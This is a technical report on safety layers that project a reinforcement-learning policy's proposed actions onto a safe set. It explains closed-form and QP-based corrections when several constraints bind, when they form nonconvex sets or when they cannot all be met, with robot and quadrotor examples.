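# Safety layers in reinforcement learning when action constraints bind together, form nonconvex sets or cannot all be met

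## What a safety layer does and what its simplest form assumes

A safety layer, or safety filter, checks each action a learned policy proposes against a set of safety constraints before it reaches the machine the policy controls. It passes on the proposed action if it is permitted and substitutes the nearest permitted action if not. Most safety layers are used in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error on a reward signal. Penalties in the reward are a weak safeguard during training because, as Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, an agent must break a constraint often enough for the penalty to take effect before it learns to avoid doing so. By then, it could already have damaged a robot arm or a datacentre cooling plant.

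The *state* is the information that describes the system at one moment, such as positions, speeds and temperatures. An *action* is what the controller sends to the system at that moment. In this report, it is always a list of real numbers, such as velocities, torques or valve settings. A *policy* is a function, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions. The policy outputs the *proposed action*, and the system receives the *executed action* after any correction.

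A *per-step constraint* must hold at every time step. Much of reinforcement learning uses a looser kind of constraint that bounds the expected total of some cost over a whole run. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in their tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe this as trading strict guarantees for average ones. A policy can satisfy such a bound and still occasionally hit something. The *safe action set* contains all the actions that satisfy every per-step constraint and every actuator limit in the current state, so it changes with the state.

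For example, a small robot moving on a flat floor chooses a velocity a = (a₁, a₂) as its action, where a₁ is forward and a₂ is to the left. Its motors limit each component to between −1 and 1 metre per second, so the possible actions fill the box [−1, 1]². The policy proposes (0.9, 0.8). Because there is a wall ahead, the action must also satisfy constraint C1, a₁ ≤ 0.2. The safe action set is the part of the box where C1 holds, and the proposal lies outside it.

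### The correction problem

The usual way to correct an action is by *projection*, which means choosing the point of the safe action set nearest to the proposed action. Write a₀ for the proposal. The layer then has to

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to gᵢ·a ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, K.

The vector gᵢ describes how strongly each component of the action affects the quantity that constraint i limits, and bᵢ is how far that quantity is from its limit in the current state. For C1, g = (1, 0) and b = 0.2. The factor ½ simplifies the derivative and does not change the solution. The problem is a *quadratic program* (QP), meaning that it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

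Each linear constraint allows only the actions on one side of a line, plane or hyperplane, a region called a half-space. The intersection of half-spaces is always *convex*, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity matters because a nonempty, closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any proposed action. A constraint is *binding* if it holds with equality at that nearest point and contributes to the shift from the proposed action to that point. Its *multiplier* λᵢ is a nonnegative number that measures how strongly it contributes.

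General-purpose software solves quadratic programs (QPs) quickly, and Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, built a layer that solves them for a robot arm. Dalal and colleagues wanted to avoid an iterative solver inside the policy network because it is awkward to implement and takes a lot of computation to run. An explicit formula also avoids two problems that Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*. Training now runs in many simulated environments in parallel, where solving one QP per action takes too much computation, and in aerospace, engineers would have to certify the solver for every flight scenario.

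### The one-constraint formula

With a single constraint g·a ≤ b, the formula takes a few lines to derive. Form the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the cost with the multiplier as its weight:

L(a, λ) = ½‖a − a₀‖² + λ(g·a − b).

The optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, have four parts:

- the derivative of L with respect to a is zero, so a = a₀ − λg;
- the action is permitted, so g·a ≤ b;
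- the multiplier is nonnegative, so λ ≥ 0;
- the multiplier is zero unless the constraint holds with equality, so λ(g·a − b) = 0.

Because the cost and the constraint are both convex, any action that meets all four conditions is the solution. Suppose first that λ = 0. Then a = a₀, and this is permitted only if the proposal was safe to begin with. Otherwise λ > 0, and the last condition forces g·a = b. Putting a = a₀ − λg into that equation gives g·a₀ − λ‖g‖² = b, which solves to λ = (g·a₀ − b)/‖g‖². The two cases combine into

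λ = max(0, (g·a₀ − b)/‖g‖²), a* = a₀ − λg.

The layer measures how much the proposed action violates the constraint and moves it back to the boundary at a right angle. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives the same expression for a constraint with a different origin, which requires an energy-like function of the state to keep decreasing.

For the robot, g·a₀ = 0.9 and ‖g‖² = 1, so λ = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the executed action is (0.2, 0.8). The forward speed drops to the limit and the sideways speed stays as proposed. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which half the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions falls as the limit rises. That quantity is ½ × 0.7² = 0.245 here, and raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.21 would lower it by about 0.007, which is λ times the change in the limit.

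### Where the linear constraints come from

Dalal and colleagues do not write their constraints down by hand. They learn them from data. Let c(s) be a safety signal in state s, such as a temperature, and let C be its upper limit. For each signal they train a neural network g(s) so that

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a,

where s′ is the next state. Requiring the right-hand side to stay below C gives g(s)·a ≤ C − c(s), which has the form of the correction problem with b = C − c(s). The model can depend on the state in a complicated way, but for any given state it is linear in the action. In their experiments the data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and a network with one layer of ten hidden neurons was enough.

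A good fit did not guarantee a good layer. When the data came from holding one random action fixed through each episode, the regression became more accurate but the layer performed worse, apparently because this explored less. The model also predicts no change in the signal when the action is zero, which suits a system whose action is a velocity but is wrong for a vehicle that coasts. For such a vehicle, the paper relies on a margin, setting the limit C somewhat inside the true limit so that the layer begins to act early.

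*Control barrier functions* derive the constraints from a model of the dynamics instead. They also address a limitation of constraining only the next state, which is that a state can satisfy every constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable, as Schoellig and colleagues note. An example is a fast car a metre from a wall. A control barrier function h is positive or zero in the states to be kept safe and negative in all others. In each safe state, some action satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This condition lets h fall inside the safe region but not at the boundary, so a system that starts safe and always obeys it stays safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) enforces such conditions through a QP and tests the method in simulation on adaptive cruise control and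 lane keeping. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly ("control-affine" dynamics), the condition is linear in the action and fits the correction problem directly. C1 can arise in this way. If the wall is d metres ahead and h = d, then dh/dt = −a₁. With α(h) = h, the condition is a₁ ≤ d, which is C1 when d is 0.2 metres. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the closed form for one barrier constraint while training a humanoid robot in simulation to avoid obstacles and climb stairs.

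### What the formula assumes

Dalal and colleagues state their result for K constraints, assuming that a safe action exists, that at most one constraint binds at the solution, and that the constraints are linear in the action. Their learned model is linear in the action by construction, but the real system may not be.

With one constraint and no actuator limits, a safe action always exists as long as g is not zero, because the constraint then defines a half-space, which is never empty. With a second constraint or a motor limit, a safe action is no longer guaranteed to exist. Motor limits are easy to forget because the published correction problem lists only the safety signals. The robot's corrected action happens to fall within its motor limits, but the formula does not ensure this.

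Even when only one constraint binds, the layer may select the wrong one. With K constraints, it computes λᵢ for each by the formula above and applies only the largest. The published proof assumes that the nonbinding constraints are satisfied with room to spare at the *corrected* action, and wrongly concludes that the formula gives them λᵢ = 0. The formula evaluates them at the *proposed* action, which may violate several constraints even if only one binds after correction. Suppose the robot's proposed action has a₁ = 0.9, and the limits are a₁ ≤ 0.2 and a₁ ≤ 0.5. The computed values are 0.7 and 0.4, so the layer correctly picks the stricter limit. But if that same limit is expressed in decimetres per second, as 10a₁ ≤ 2, its value falls to (9 − 2)/100 = 0.07. The layer then picks the laxer limit and sends the robot towards the wall at 0.5.

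This can be fixed by dividing each gᵢ and bᵢ by the length of gᵢ before comparing the λᵢ. Each λᵢ then equals the distance from the proposal to half-space i. The true solution lies in all the half-spaces, so no half-space is farther from the proposal than the solution is, and if only one constraint binds, its half-space is the farthest. A layer that mixes temperatures with pressures, or one whose learned gᵢ vary in length from state to state, should include this step. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning methods, avoids the problem by giving the closed form only for a layer with a single constraint in total.

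The authors give a geometric reason for assuming that at most one constraint binds at a time. When an agent avoids obstacles and the distance to each is a separate constraint, only one obstacle is the nearest at any time. They also report that being near corners caused no problems in their tests. For systems whose constraints do intersect, they suggest learning one joint model, for instance of the smaller of two wall distances. They tried this briefly on their simplest task and found similar results. However, that task involves a ball on a line between two end points, which never meets both limits at once, so the trial provides little evidence about corners.

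The main tests covered four simulated tasks. In two, the policy sets the velocity of a ball that chases a moving target, along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fires the thrusters of a spaceship that must reach a target in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena. Over ten training runs per task, no episode with the layer ended in a violation. Without the layer, a significant share of the same learning algorithm's episodes ended in one, even with an added penalty for approaching the walls whose range was tuned for each task. The layer also sped up learning, and on the spaceship tasks the algorithm learned nothing useful without it.

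These results are strong evidence for the layer as a whole but weaker evidence about corners. The line and the corridor have no corners, so only the cube and the diamond can test them. In the cube, the layer's limits for each coordinate of the ball were 0.1 and 0.9, but an episode counted as a violation only if the ball left the range from 0 to 1, and the target stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. A correction that enforced the limit at one face but not at the adjacent face could therefore let the ball pass the inner limit near a corner without this counting as a violation. The spaceship tasks had a similar margin along the walls. So the tests support the formula when it is used with a margin, on tasks where the policy has little reason to go into corners.

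The formula also does not guarantee safety when its condition on binding constraints holds trivially. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested it in two driving simulators with a single safety signal, equal to 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so no second safety constraint could bind. On a speed-limit task, the layer still allowed about 76 unsafe steps per episode of at most 500, while an unconstrained learner broke the limit at almost every step. In traffic, it allowed about 13 per episode of at most 1,000. They attribute the violations to error in the linear approximation and to the correction looking only one step ahead. Their set-up was also less favourable to the linear model than the original one, because a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, unlike a distance, has no useful slope for most of its range, and because they trained the model alongside the policy instead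 of beforehand.

### Where the simple form breaks down

Two more constraints complete the robot example. C2, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5, represents a slanted barrier ahead and to the left. C3, a₁ ≥ 0.6, sets a minimum forward speed, for example because a vehicle is approaching from behind.

Suppose C1 and C2 apply together. The formula as published gives 0.7 for C1 and (1.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.6 for C2, so it corrects for C1 and returns (0.2, 0.8), whose components add up to twice what C2 allows. Rescaling does not help, because C2 then has the larger value and the result, (0.3, 0.2), breaks C1. Both constraints bind at the nearest safe action, so the layer has to solve for their multipliers together. Such cases are common. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) drops the one-constraint assumption because agents that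 must avoid each other constrain one another symmetrically. The quadrotor layer in *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) puts five linear constraints on three torques. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) shows that even when a proposal breaks only one constraint, the repair may push the action across a second constraint that the proposal had satisfied.

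A pillar straight ahead creates a different problem. The robot can pass on the left or the right, but a velocity halfway between a safe left turn and a safe right turn leads into the pillar. The safe action set is therefore nonconvex, and nearby walls on both sides may split it into separate pieces. A single linear constraint can keep only one side of the pillar, perhaps the worse one. Even with the exact set, an action can meet the optimality conditions when some action on the other side is closer to the proposal. Barrier functions do not remove this problem for a controller that acts in discrete steps. Schoellig and colleagues note that the condition on the next state is convex if h at that state is a concave function of the action, but the distance to a round pillar is not concave.

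Finally, the safe action set may be empty. No velocity satisfies both a₁ ≤ 0.2 and a₁ ≥ 0.6, but the formula still returns an answer. The proposal already meets C3, so C3 gets a multiplier of zero, and the layer outputs (0.2, 0.8), 0.4 short of the required speed, without any warning. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) studies a robot that faces more than 200 constraints at a time and describes its wrist caught between two shelves that are too close together. Each shelf's constraint requires the wrist to move away from that shelf, and no motion satisfies both, although the arm could slide out safely between them.

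## Correcting an action when several constraints bind at once

When C1 and C2 both apply, the robot's nearest safe action is (0.2, 0.3), where the two boundaries cross. The layer finds this action by solving one system of equations for both multipliers.

The optimality conditions are the same as before, with one term for each constraint. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives a = a₀ − λ₁g₁ − λ₂g₂, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (1, 1). If both constraints hold with equality, then

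λ₁ + λ₂ = 0.7
λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 1.2.

The numbers on the right are the amounts by which the proposal (0.9, 0.8) exceeds the two limits. The coefficients on the left are the inner products g₁·g₁ = 1, g₁·g₂ = 1 and g₂·g₂ = 2. The solution is λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5. When C1 applied alone, λ₁ was 0.7. It is smaller here because the correction for C2 already reduces the forward speed by 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for C1 to remove. The executed action is a distance of 0.86 from the proposal.

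For any set of binding constraints, stack their vectors gᵢ as the rows of a matrix G and their limits in a vector b. The same steps give

λ = (GGᵀ)⁻¹(Ga₀ − b), a = a₀ − Gᵀλ.

This is as explicit as the one-constraint formula if the rows of G are linearly independent, but the hard part is knowing which constraints belong in G.

### Correcting for one constraint after another

Applying the one-constraint formula to each constraint in turn can change the action more than necessary, and the result depends on the order. Correcting for C1 first moves the robot's action to (0.2, 0.8), and correcting for C2 then moves it to (−0.05, 0.55). In the other order, the action moves to (0.3, 0.2) and then to (0.2, 0.2). Both final actions are safe, but they are 0.98 and 0.92 from the proposal, and the first makes the robot back away from the wall unnecessarily.

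Both results were safe partly by luck. Correcting for constraint j changes the value of constraint i by −λⱼ(gᵢ·gⱼ), so each correction also helps with the other constraint when the inner product is positive, as it is for C1 and C2, but undoes part of the other correction when it is negative. If C2 is replaced by the constraint a₂ − a₁ ≤ 0.2, which the proposal satisfies, correcting for C1 gives (0.2, 0.8), which breaks the new constraint. Correcting for that gives (0.4, 0.6), which breaks C1 again. Each further round halves the error, and the action approaches (0.2, 0.4), but a layer that makes a single pass sends the robot towards the wall at twice the permitted speed.

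Repeatedly correcting the action for each constraint in turn converges to a safe action if the constraints are linear and a safe action exists, but not always to the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm, a standard variant, converges to the nearest safe action, called the projection. It stores each constraint's last correction and adds it back before correcting for that constraint again.

### Enumerating the constraints that may bind

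The direct way to find the binding constraints is to try every candidate set. In an n-dimensional action space, no more than n constraint vectors can be linearly independent. More than n boundaries may meet at the solution, but some independent subset of them always gives the same action with nonnegative multipliers. So the layer can ignore larger sets. For each remaining set, it

1. skips the set if its constraint vectors are linearly dependent;
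2. computes λ and a from the formula above;
3. accepts a if it satisfies all the constraints, including those outside the set, and no multiplier is negative.

With an empty active set, the robot's proposed action is unchanged and violates both constraints. With {C1} or {C2}, the corrected action violates the other constraint. With {C1, C2}, the corrected action is (0.2, 0.3), which satisfies both constraints and the motor limits. Its multipliers are also positive, so the search ends.

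The test for negative multipliers is easy to leave out because the corrected action may be safe even without it. Suppose the limit in C1 were 0.4 instead of 0.2. The proposal still breaks both constraints, and treating both as binding gives (0.4, 0.1), which is safe. But the multiplier of C1 is −0.2, which means the formula moves the action to the boundary of C1 unnecessarily. The nearest safe action is (0.3, 0.2), where only C2 binds.

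Goel uses these two tests to avoid searching every set. The layer first treats exactly the violated constraints as binding. If the result passes both tests, the layer accepts it; otherwise, it searches the other sets. The first guess is always right when the constraint vectors are at right angles to one another. When the proposal violates a single constraint, the guess is right if that constraint's vector has a nonnegative inner product with all the others. In a simulation of a point mass steering past two round obstacles, the guess failed during part of the run because of a negative multiplier, and the search then found the exact answer. The method took 17 microseconds per step on average, against 658 for a standard QP solver, making it about 39 times faster. The slowest step, which is what matters for a controller with a fixed deadline, was only 5 times faster. The simulation also had only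 two constraints, so there were only four sets to search.

The number of candidate sets for K constraints in n dimensions is the sum of the binomial coefficients "K choose k" for k from 0 to n, or to K if that is smaller. It grows quickly:

| Problem | Constraints | Action dimensions | Candidate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot, with C1, C2 and four motor limits | 6 | 2 | 22 |
| Quadrotor torques, Cesareo and colleagues | 5 | 3 | 26 |
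| Robot arm, *OptLayer* | 56 | 6 | about 37 million |
| Three quadrotors, Mestres and colleagues | 72 | 9 | about 10¹¹ |
| A large humanoid-scale problem | 200 | 17 | about 2 × 10²⁴ |

Enumeration is practical for the first two problems, where a graphics processor can also test all the sets in parallel, but not for the last two. When several constraints act in the same direction, as a₁ ≤ 0.2 and a₁ ≤ 1 do, only the tightest matters, and the others can be dropped before enumeration.

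Mestres and colleagues timed enumeration against OSQP, a widely used QP solver, on 500 random problems of each size. Enumeration was faster with few constraints and many action dimensions, and OSQP was faster with many constraints and few dimensions. But the test enumerated every subset of the constraints, when subsets no larger than the number of action dimensions would have been enough. With ten constraints and two dimensions, that means 1,024 subsets instead of 56, so the comparison probably understates how fast enumeration can be in low dimensions.

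The layer saves time mainly by skipping the search on most steps. A system's state changes little from one step to the next, so the same constraints usually bind, and the layer first applies the two tests to the previous step's set. If the set passes, the answer is exact. Otherwise, the layer calls a full solver. For the three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, the layer needed the solver on 112 of 2,000 steps and ran 6.74 times faster on average than solving the QP every time. In an aircraft example with two inputs, it needed a search on 8 of 3,000 steps. The method also shortened training iterations with 4,096 simulated environments in parallel, and it saved more time as the number of obstacles grew.

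Switching from one set to another does not make the executed action jump. For barrier constraints, *SafeSpace* (2026) states that the action varies continuously with the state if, in every safe state, some action satisfies all the constraints with room to spare. The output of the one-constraint formula, however, jumps between points such as (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.2) when C2 overtakes C1 as the constraint with the largest value.

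At a corner, the executed action can stay the same when the proposed action changes slightly. The robot still executes (0.2, 0.3), so the policy receives no gradient through the layer there, as Gros, Zanon and Bemporad found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020).

### Active-set and interior-point solvers

General QP solvers avoid the full enumeration. An *active-set method* keeps a working set of constraints that it treats as binding and updates this set a little at a time. One common version starts at the proposed action with an empty working set. It adds a violated constraint, solves the equations for the new set, and drops any constraint whose multiplier would become negative on the way. It stops when the action satisfies every constraint. For the robot, it might add C2 first and move to (0.3, 0.2), find that C1 is violated, add C1, and arrive at (0.2, 0.3)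 after two changes. The number of changes can still be exponential in the worst case, but it is usually close to the number of binding constraints. Starting with the previous step's working set can reduce it further.

An *interior-point method* corrects the action without having to identify which constraints bind. Let sᵢ = bᵢ − gᵢ·a be the room left in constraint i. The exact conditions require λᵢsᵢ = 0, so either the multiplier λᵢ is zero or the constraint holds with equality. The method replaces this condition with λᵢsᵢ = μ for a small positive number μ, keeps every λᵢ and sᵢ positive, and reduces μ towards zero, solving one system of linear equations per iteration. With μ = 0.01, the robot's action is (0.161, 0.318), a little inside both limits. With μ = 0.0001, it is (0.1995, 0.3003). The number of iterations hardly depends on the number of constraints, but each iteration takes more computation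 as the problem grows.

OSQP belongs to a third family, operator-splitting methods, which alternate between solving a linear system and clipping the constraint values to their limits. Each iteration takes little compute, but OSQP meets the constraints only to within a set tolerance. A safety layer that uses it should therefore make its limits tighter than the true ones by at least that tolerance.

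*OptLayer* was an early safety layer that put a full quadratic program (QP) inside the policy network and solved it with an interior-point method. Each action was a step in the six joint angles of an industrial arm. The program had 36 constraints on joint position, velocity and torque, and 20 to prevent collisions. Torque depends on acceleration, but estimating acceleration from successive joint steps makes the torque limits linear in the action. The collision constraints limit how fast the arm may approach an object, and this limit falls to zero at a chosen safety distance.

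The program usually converged in about five iterations, but the layer always ran ten because a graphics processor handles a batch of problems together. The layer also gave every problem the same number of rows, replacing any collision constraint not in force with a copy of another constraint. This added 4 milliseconds to a step of 60, which is a small delay for this simulator but would take up most of the training time in a much faster one. With a fixed number of iterations, the solver may also stop before a hard problem has converged. The resulting action may be unsafe, so a layer of this kind should check the constraints again before it passes the action on.

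With the safety layer in place, the arm never collided in 7,000 simulated training episodes, while the unconstrained policy learned to reach its target but not to avoid collisions. A real arm then trained on a simpler reaching task for six hours beside a cake without touching it. The result depends on constraints that engineers derived from the arm's published specifications and on knowing where the obstacle was.

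Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also use a numerical solver, and they add penalized slack variables that loosen the constraints when no safe action exists.

### Approximate correction with a pseudo-inverse

When thousands of environments run in parallel, even a small exact search can slow training. A cheaper correction uses one matrix operation. Let v be the vector of violations, with zeros for the satisfied constraints, and let A contain all the constraint vectors as rows. The correction is

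a ← a − kAᵀ(AAᵀ + δI)⁻¹v,

where k is an adjustable gain and δ is a small positive damping number. The matrix multiplying v is a damped *pseudo-inverse* of A, a substitute for the inverse when A is not square or its rows are dependent.

With k = 1, no damping and only C1 and C2 in A, this gives the robot the exact answer. With δ = 0.1, it gives (0.221, 0.327), which violates C1 by 0.02 and C2 by 0.05. But damping is often unavoidable, because A may include both an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity. Their vectors are exactly opposite, so AAᵀ cannot be inverted without damping. Such a pair also weakens the correction. When one limit is violated, its entry requires a change but the opposite limit's zero entry requires none, so the least-squares solution removes only half the violation. A larger gain or several passes can remove the rest, but a layer should not rely on a single pass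 without checking the result.

A related family of methods moves the action along the surface where the constraints hold. These methods also solve a linear system at each step. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in many practical cases they can do this only if there are no more active constraints than action dimensions.

### A joint program compared with a sequence

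CALOS, the quadrotor layer of Cesareo and colleagues, allows a direct comparison of joint and sequential correction. The policy outputs a thrust and three torques, and the layer corrects only the torques. Four of its five constraints keep the predicted roll and pitch at the next step within 60°. The fifth, a Lyapunov condition, requires an energy-like quantity V, made up of tilt error and rotation speed, to fall at a rate of at least cV. One version, CALOS-QP, solves the joint program exactly by enumerating the 26 sets. Another, CALOS-P, uses the damped pseudo-inverse.

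The sequential version, Cascade, first corrects the tilt, then multiplies the whole torque by a factor between 0 and 1 to meet the Lyapunov condition, and then checks the tilt again. Unlike projection, scaling shrinks every component of the action by the same factor. If the robot on the floor met C1 by scaling its velocity, it would move at (0.2, 0.18) and lose most of its sideways speed, which C1 does not restrict. The effect is worse for the quadrotor, because a large tracking error makes V large, which drives the factor towards zero and removes the torque just when the quadrotor needs it to recover. Even zero torque may not meet the condition. If V has to fall faster than it would without torque, the quadrotor must apply torque in a particular direction, and shrinking the torque cannot achieve that. A joint program can remove the harmful part of the torque and keep or add the useful part.

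The authors trained six policies, one with each correction method and one with none, for about a billion time steps. They tested the policies on the training path and on two unseen paths, a harder one and a circle. Runs on the unseen paths started well away from the path. They counted a mean sideways error above 0.20 metres as a failure. They measured roll in a separate test on the training path, again with a large starting offset.

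| Method | Error on harder path (m) | Error on circle (m) | Largest roll | Episodes over 60° | Longest violation (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 0.171 | 0.165 | 116.9° | 4,096 | 6 |
| Tilt constraints only | 0.107 | 0.040 | 68.7° | 1,122 | 3 |
| Lyapunov scaling only | 0.256 | 0.569 | 180.0° | 2,988 | 27 |
| Cascade | 0.243 | 0.352 | 175.4° | 1,599 | 14 |
| CALOS-P | 0.076 | 0.043 | 71.5° | 4,096 | 3 |
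| CALOS-QP | 0.113 | 0.042 | 99.9° | 3,069 | 9 |

The tracking results support the case against scaling, since both methods that used it failed on both unseen paths. They are weaker evidence for the fifth constraint, because the layer with only tilt constraints tracked about as well as CALOS-QP and had fewer and smaller violations. The paper's text is more favourable than its tables in two places. It lists errors below 0.08 metres for both CALOS versions on the unseen paths, but CALOS-QP had an error of 0.113 metres on the harder one. Its conclusion gives three as the maximum number of consecutive steps in violation, which is true only of CALOS-P.

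The episode counts are hard to interpret because the caption gives 200 episodes, but they go up to 4,096, the number of parallel environments in training. If 4,096 is the total, CALOS-QP exceeded the limit in 75% of episodes and Cascade in 39%, although Cascade's worst cases were far more extreme.

CALOS-QP found a solution to its program at every step of every test, but the quadrotor still rolled to almost 100°. Without a starting offset, it never broke the roll limit on the training path. The paper attributes the remaining violations to the first moments of recovery from a large error, a situation absent from training. Another possible reason is that the program contains no torque limits. The tilt constraints set upper and lower limits on two quantities, and the Lyapunov condition adds a third direction, so with unlimited torque a solution exists whenever the three directions are independent.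 The motors may be unable to produce the torque that solution requires. The tilt prediction is also a linear approximation over a single step. A solution to the program is therefore safe only if the constraints describe what the machine can do, however exact the solver is.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on a quadrotor with three simultaneous constraints: a ceiling at 3 metres and a limit of 1 metre to each side. None of the trained policies violated any constraint from 1,000 starting states. The method builds on a set of states around hover that lies strictly inside all three limits and has its own feedback controller.

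### Merging constraints into one

Replacing the constraints with a single one also avoids solving for several multipliers. If each barrier function hᵢ must stay nonnegative, it is enough to keep the smallest of them nonnegative. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) notes that a QP with all the barrier constraints keeps the system in this same set. The merged constraint needs only the one-constraint formula, which is useful when a robot senses many obstacle points. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) merges a quadrotor's constraints for this reason.

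The minimum has a kink wherever the nearest obstacle changes. Its gradient jumps there, and so can the corrected action. Motors may be unable to follow such jumps accurately, as Molnar and Ames point out in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023). The usual remedy is the *soft minimum*,

h = −(1/ρ) ln(e^(−ρh₁) + … + e^(−ρh_N)),

where ρ > 0 sets the sharpness. *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) gives its error: it lies below the true minimum by at most (ln N)/ρ. So it errs on the safe side, but at a cost in space. With distances in metres, 16 obstacles and ρ = 10, the extra margin can reach 0.28 metres, enough to close a doorway. With ρ = 100 it is at most 0.03 metres, but the gradient again changes almost as abruptly as at the kink. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026)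 describes the same trade-off for barriers learned by a neural network.

The gradient of the soft minimum is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with most of the weight on the smallest hᵢ. An action can therefore satisfy the merged constraint and still violate one of the original constraints. Suppose C1 and C2 come from barriers with current values 0.2 and 0.5. With ρ = 10, the merged constraint is roughly a₁ + 0.05a₂ ≤ 0.195, and the corrected action is (0.16, 0.76), which violates C2 by a wide margin. In continuous time this is still safe, because the second barrier gains weight as the robot approaches it. With long time steps, the correction may come too late.

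Averaging can also cancel the gradient completely. Midway between two parallel walls, the two gradients are equal and opposite, so the merged constraint does not depend on the robot's sideways velocity. If the clearance on each side is 0.05 metres and ρ = 10, the soft minimum is about −0.02. The merged condition then requires the soft minimum to rise, which no velocity can achieve, even though standing still would be safe. Mestres and colleagues describe both problems as general drawbacks of merging, which can shrink the safe set and does not guarantee that a permitted action exists. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) adds that merging often destroys convexity. In its example of a robot among obstacle points, the merged function fails to identify a collision-free convex region that the separate functions could provide.

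Merging is most useful for many similar, widely spaced obstacles. For a few constraints that meet at corners, the joint QP takes little enough compute to be practical and leaves each constraint unchanged.

### Choosing the distance

The projection depends on how the layer measures distance. A weighted version minimises (a − a₀)ᵀW(a − a₀), where W is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that penalises changes in some directions more than in others. The choice of W affects which safe action the layer picks, but not which actions are safe. With one constraint, if the proposed action a₀ breaks it, the corrected action is a = a₀ − λW⁻¹g, where λ = (g·a₀ − b)/(gᵀW⁻¹g).

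The weights can also change which constraints bind. If the distance weights sideways changes four times as heavily as forward ones, the nearest action that satisfies C2 is (−0.06, 0.56). This action also satisfies C1, so C1 no longer binds. The robot backs up slightly to preserve its sideways speed. Whether that is better depends on the task. The ordinary distance is no more neutral, because if one component of the action is a torque and another a valve setting, their units determine the weights.

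This freedom can make the computation easier. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) choose W so that the constraint directions are at right angles under the new distance, meaning gᵢᵀW⁻¹gⱼ = 0 for each pair of different directions. The layer can then clip each constrained quantity to its limits separately and convert the results back to an action, which solves the weighted QP exactly. For the robot, the constrained quantities are a₁ and a₁ + a₂. Clipping their values from (0.9, 1.7) to (0.2, 0.5) gives the action (0.2, 0.3), as before. For the proposed action (0.1, 0.8), this method gives (0.1, 0.4), whereas the ordinary projection gives (−0.1, 0.6).

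The method works only if the constraints act along no more independent directions than the action has dimensions, and if the actuator limits lie along those same directions. The robot's limit on a₂ alone does not meet these requirements. In an aircraft example that does meet them, the upper and lower limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load make six constraints, but these act along only two directions of the two control inputs. In a nonlinear flight simulation, clipping two numbers kept all three quantities within their limits. An earlier type of closed-form filter, which handled only roll rate and sideslip, let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g against a limit of 0.008 g.

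The weights can instead reflect how much each change harms the task. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, take them from the action-value function Q(s, a), which gives the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. If the proposal a₀ maximises Q, the slope of Q there is zero, and close to a₀

Q(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a₀) − ½(a − a₀)ᵀW(a − a₀),

where W is minus the matrix of second derivatives of Q with respect to the action. Minimising the weighted distance then maximises this approximation of Q over the safe actions. If Q is exactly quadratic in the action, the layer finds the best safe action and not merely the nearest. Maximising Q directly would also do this, but that problem is generally nonconvex and slow to solve.

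For other functions, the loss in Q compared with the best safe action is at most LD³/(3μ³), where L limits how fast the second derivatives change, μ² is a lower bound on the curvature, and D bounds the weighted length of the correction. The weighted projection is guaranteed to do at least as well as the ordinary one only when its advantage in the quadratic approximation exceeds this bound. This condition favours large corrections and strongly curved, nearly quadratic value functions. A neural network trained in the usual way may not have the required curvature, so Lin and Xu fit Q with hand-designed features and add penalties that encourage such curvature. Error in the learned curvature adds another term to the bound.

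The method was tested on one simulated quadrotor task with spherical obstacles. The quadrotor followed its reference path more closely near the obstacles than it did with the ordinary projection, and the two methods needed similar amounts of computation. The derivation assumes that the proposed action maximises the learned Q, but the proposals came from a predictive controller, which is not guaranteed to do that. If the slope of Q at the proposal is not zero, the weighted distance doesn't account for the direction in which the reward would improve. The same problem arises whenever a policy adds random noise to its actions to explore.

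## Correcting an action when the safe set is nonconvex or disconnected

A vehicle heading for an obstacle can only choose a steering command between −1 and 1. Commands up to −0.3 take it past on the left, commands from 0.5 upwards take it past on the right, and anything in between causes a collision. The safe action set therefore has two separate pieces, [−1, −0.3] and [0.5, 1]. If the policy proposes 0.09, the nearest safe action is −0.3. If it proposes 0.11, the nearest is 0.5. Both corrections have length 0.39, but a change of 0.02 in the proposal moves the executed action by 0.8, which is 40% of the steering range.

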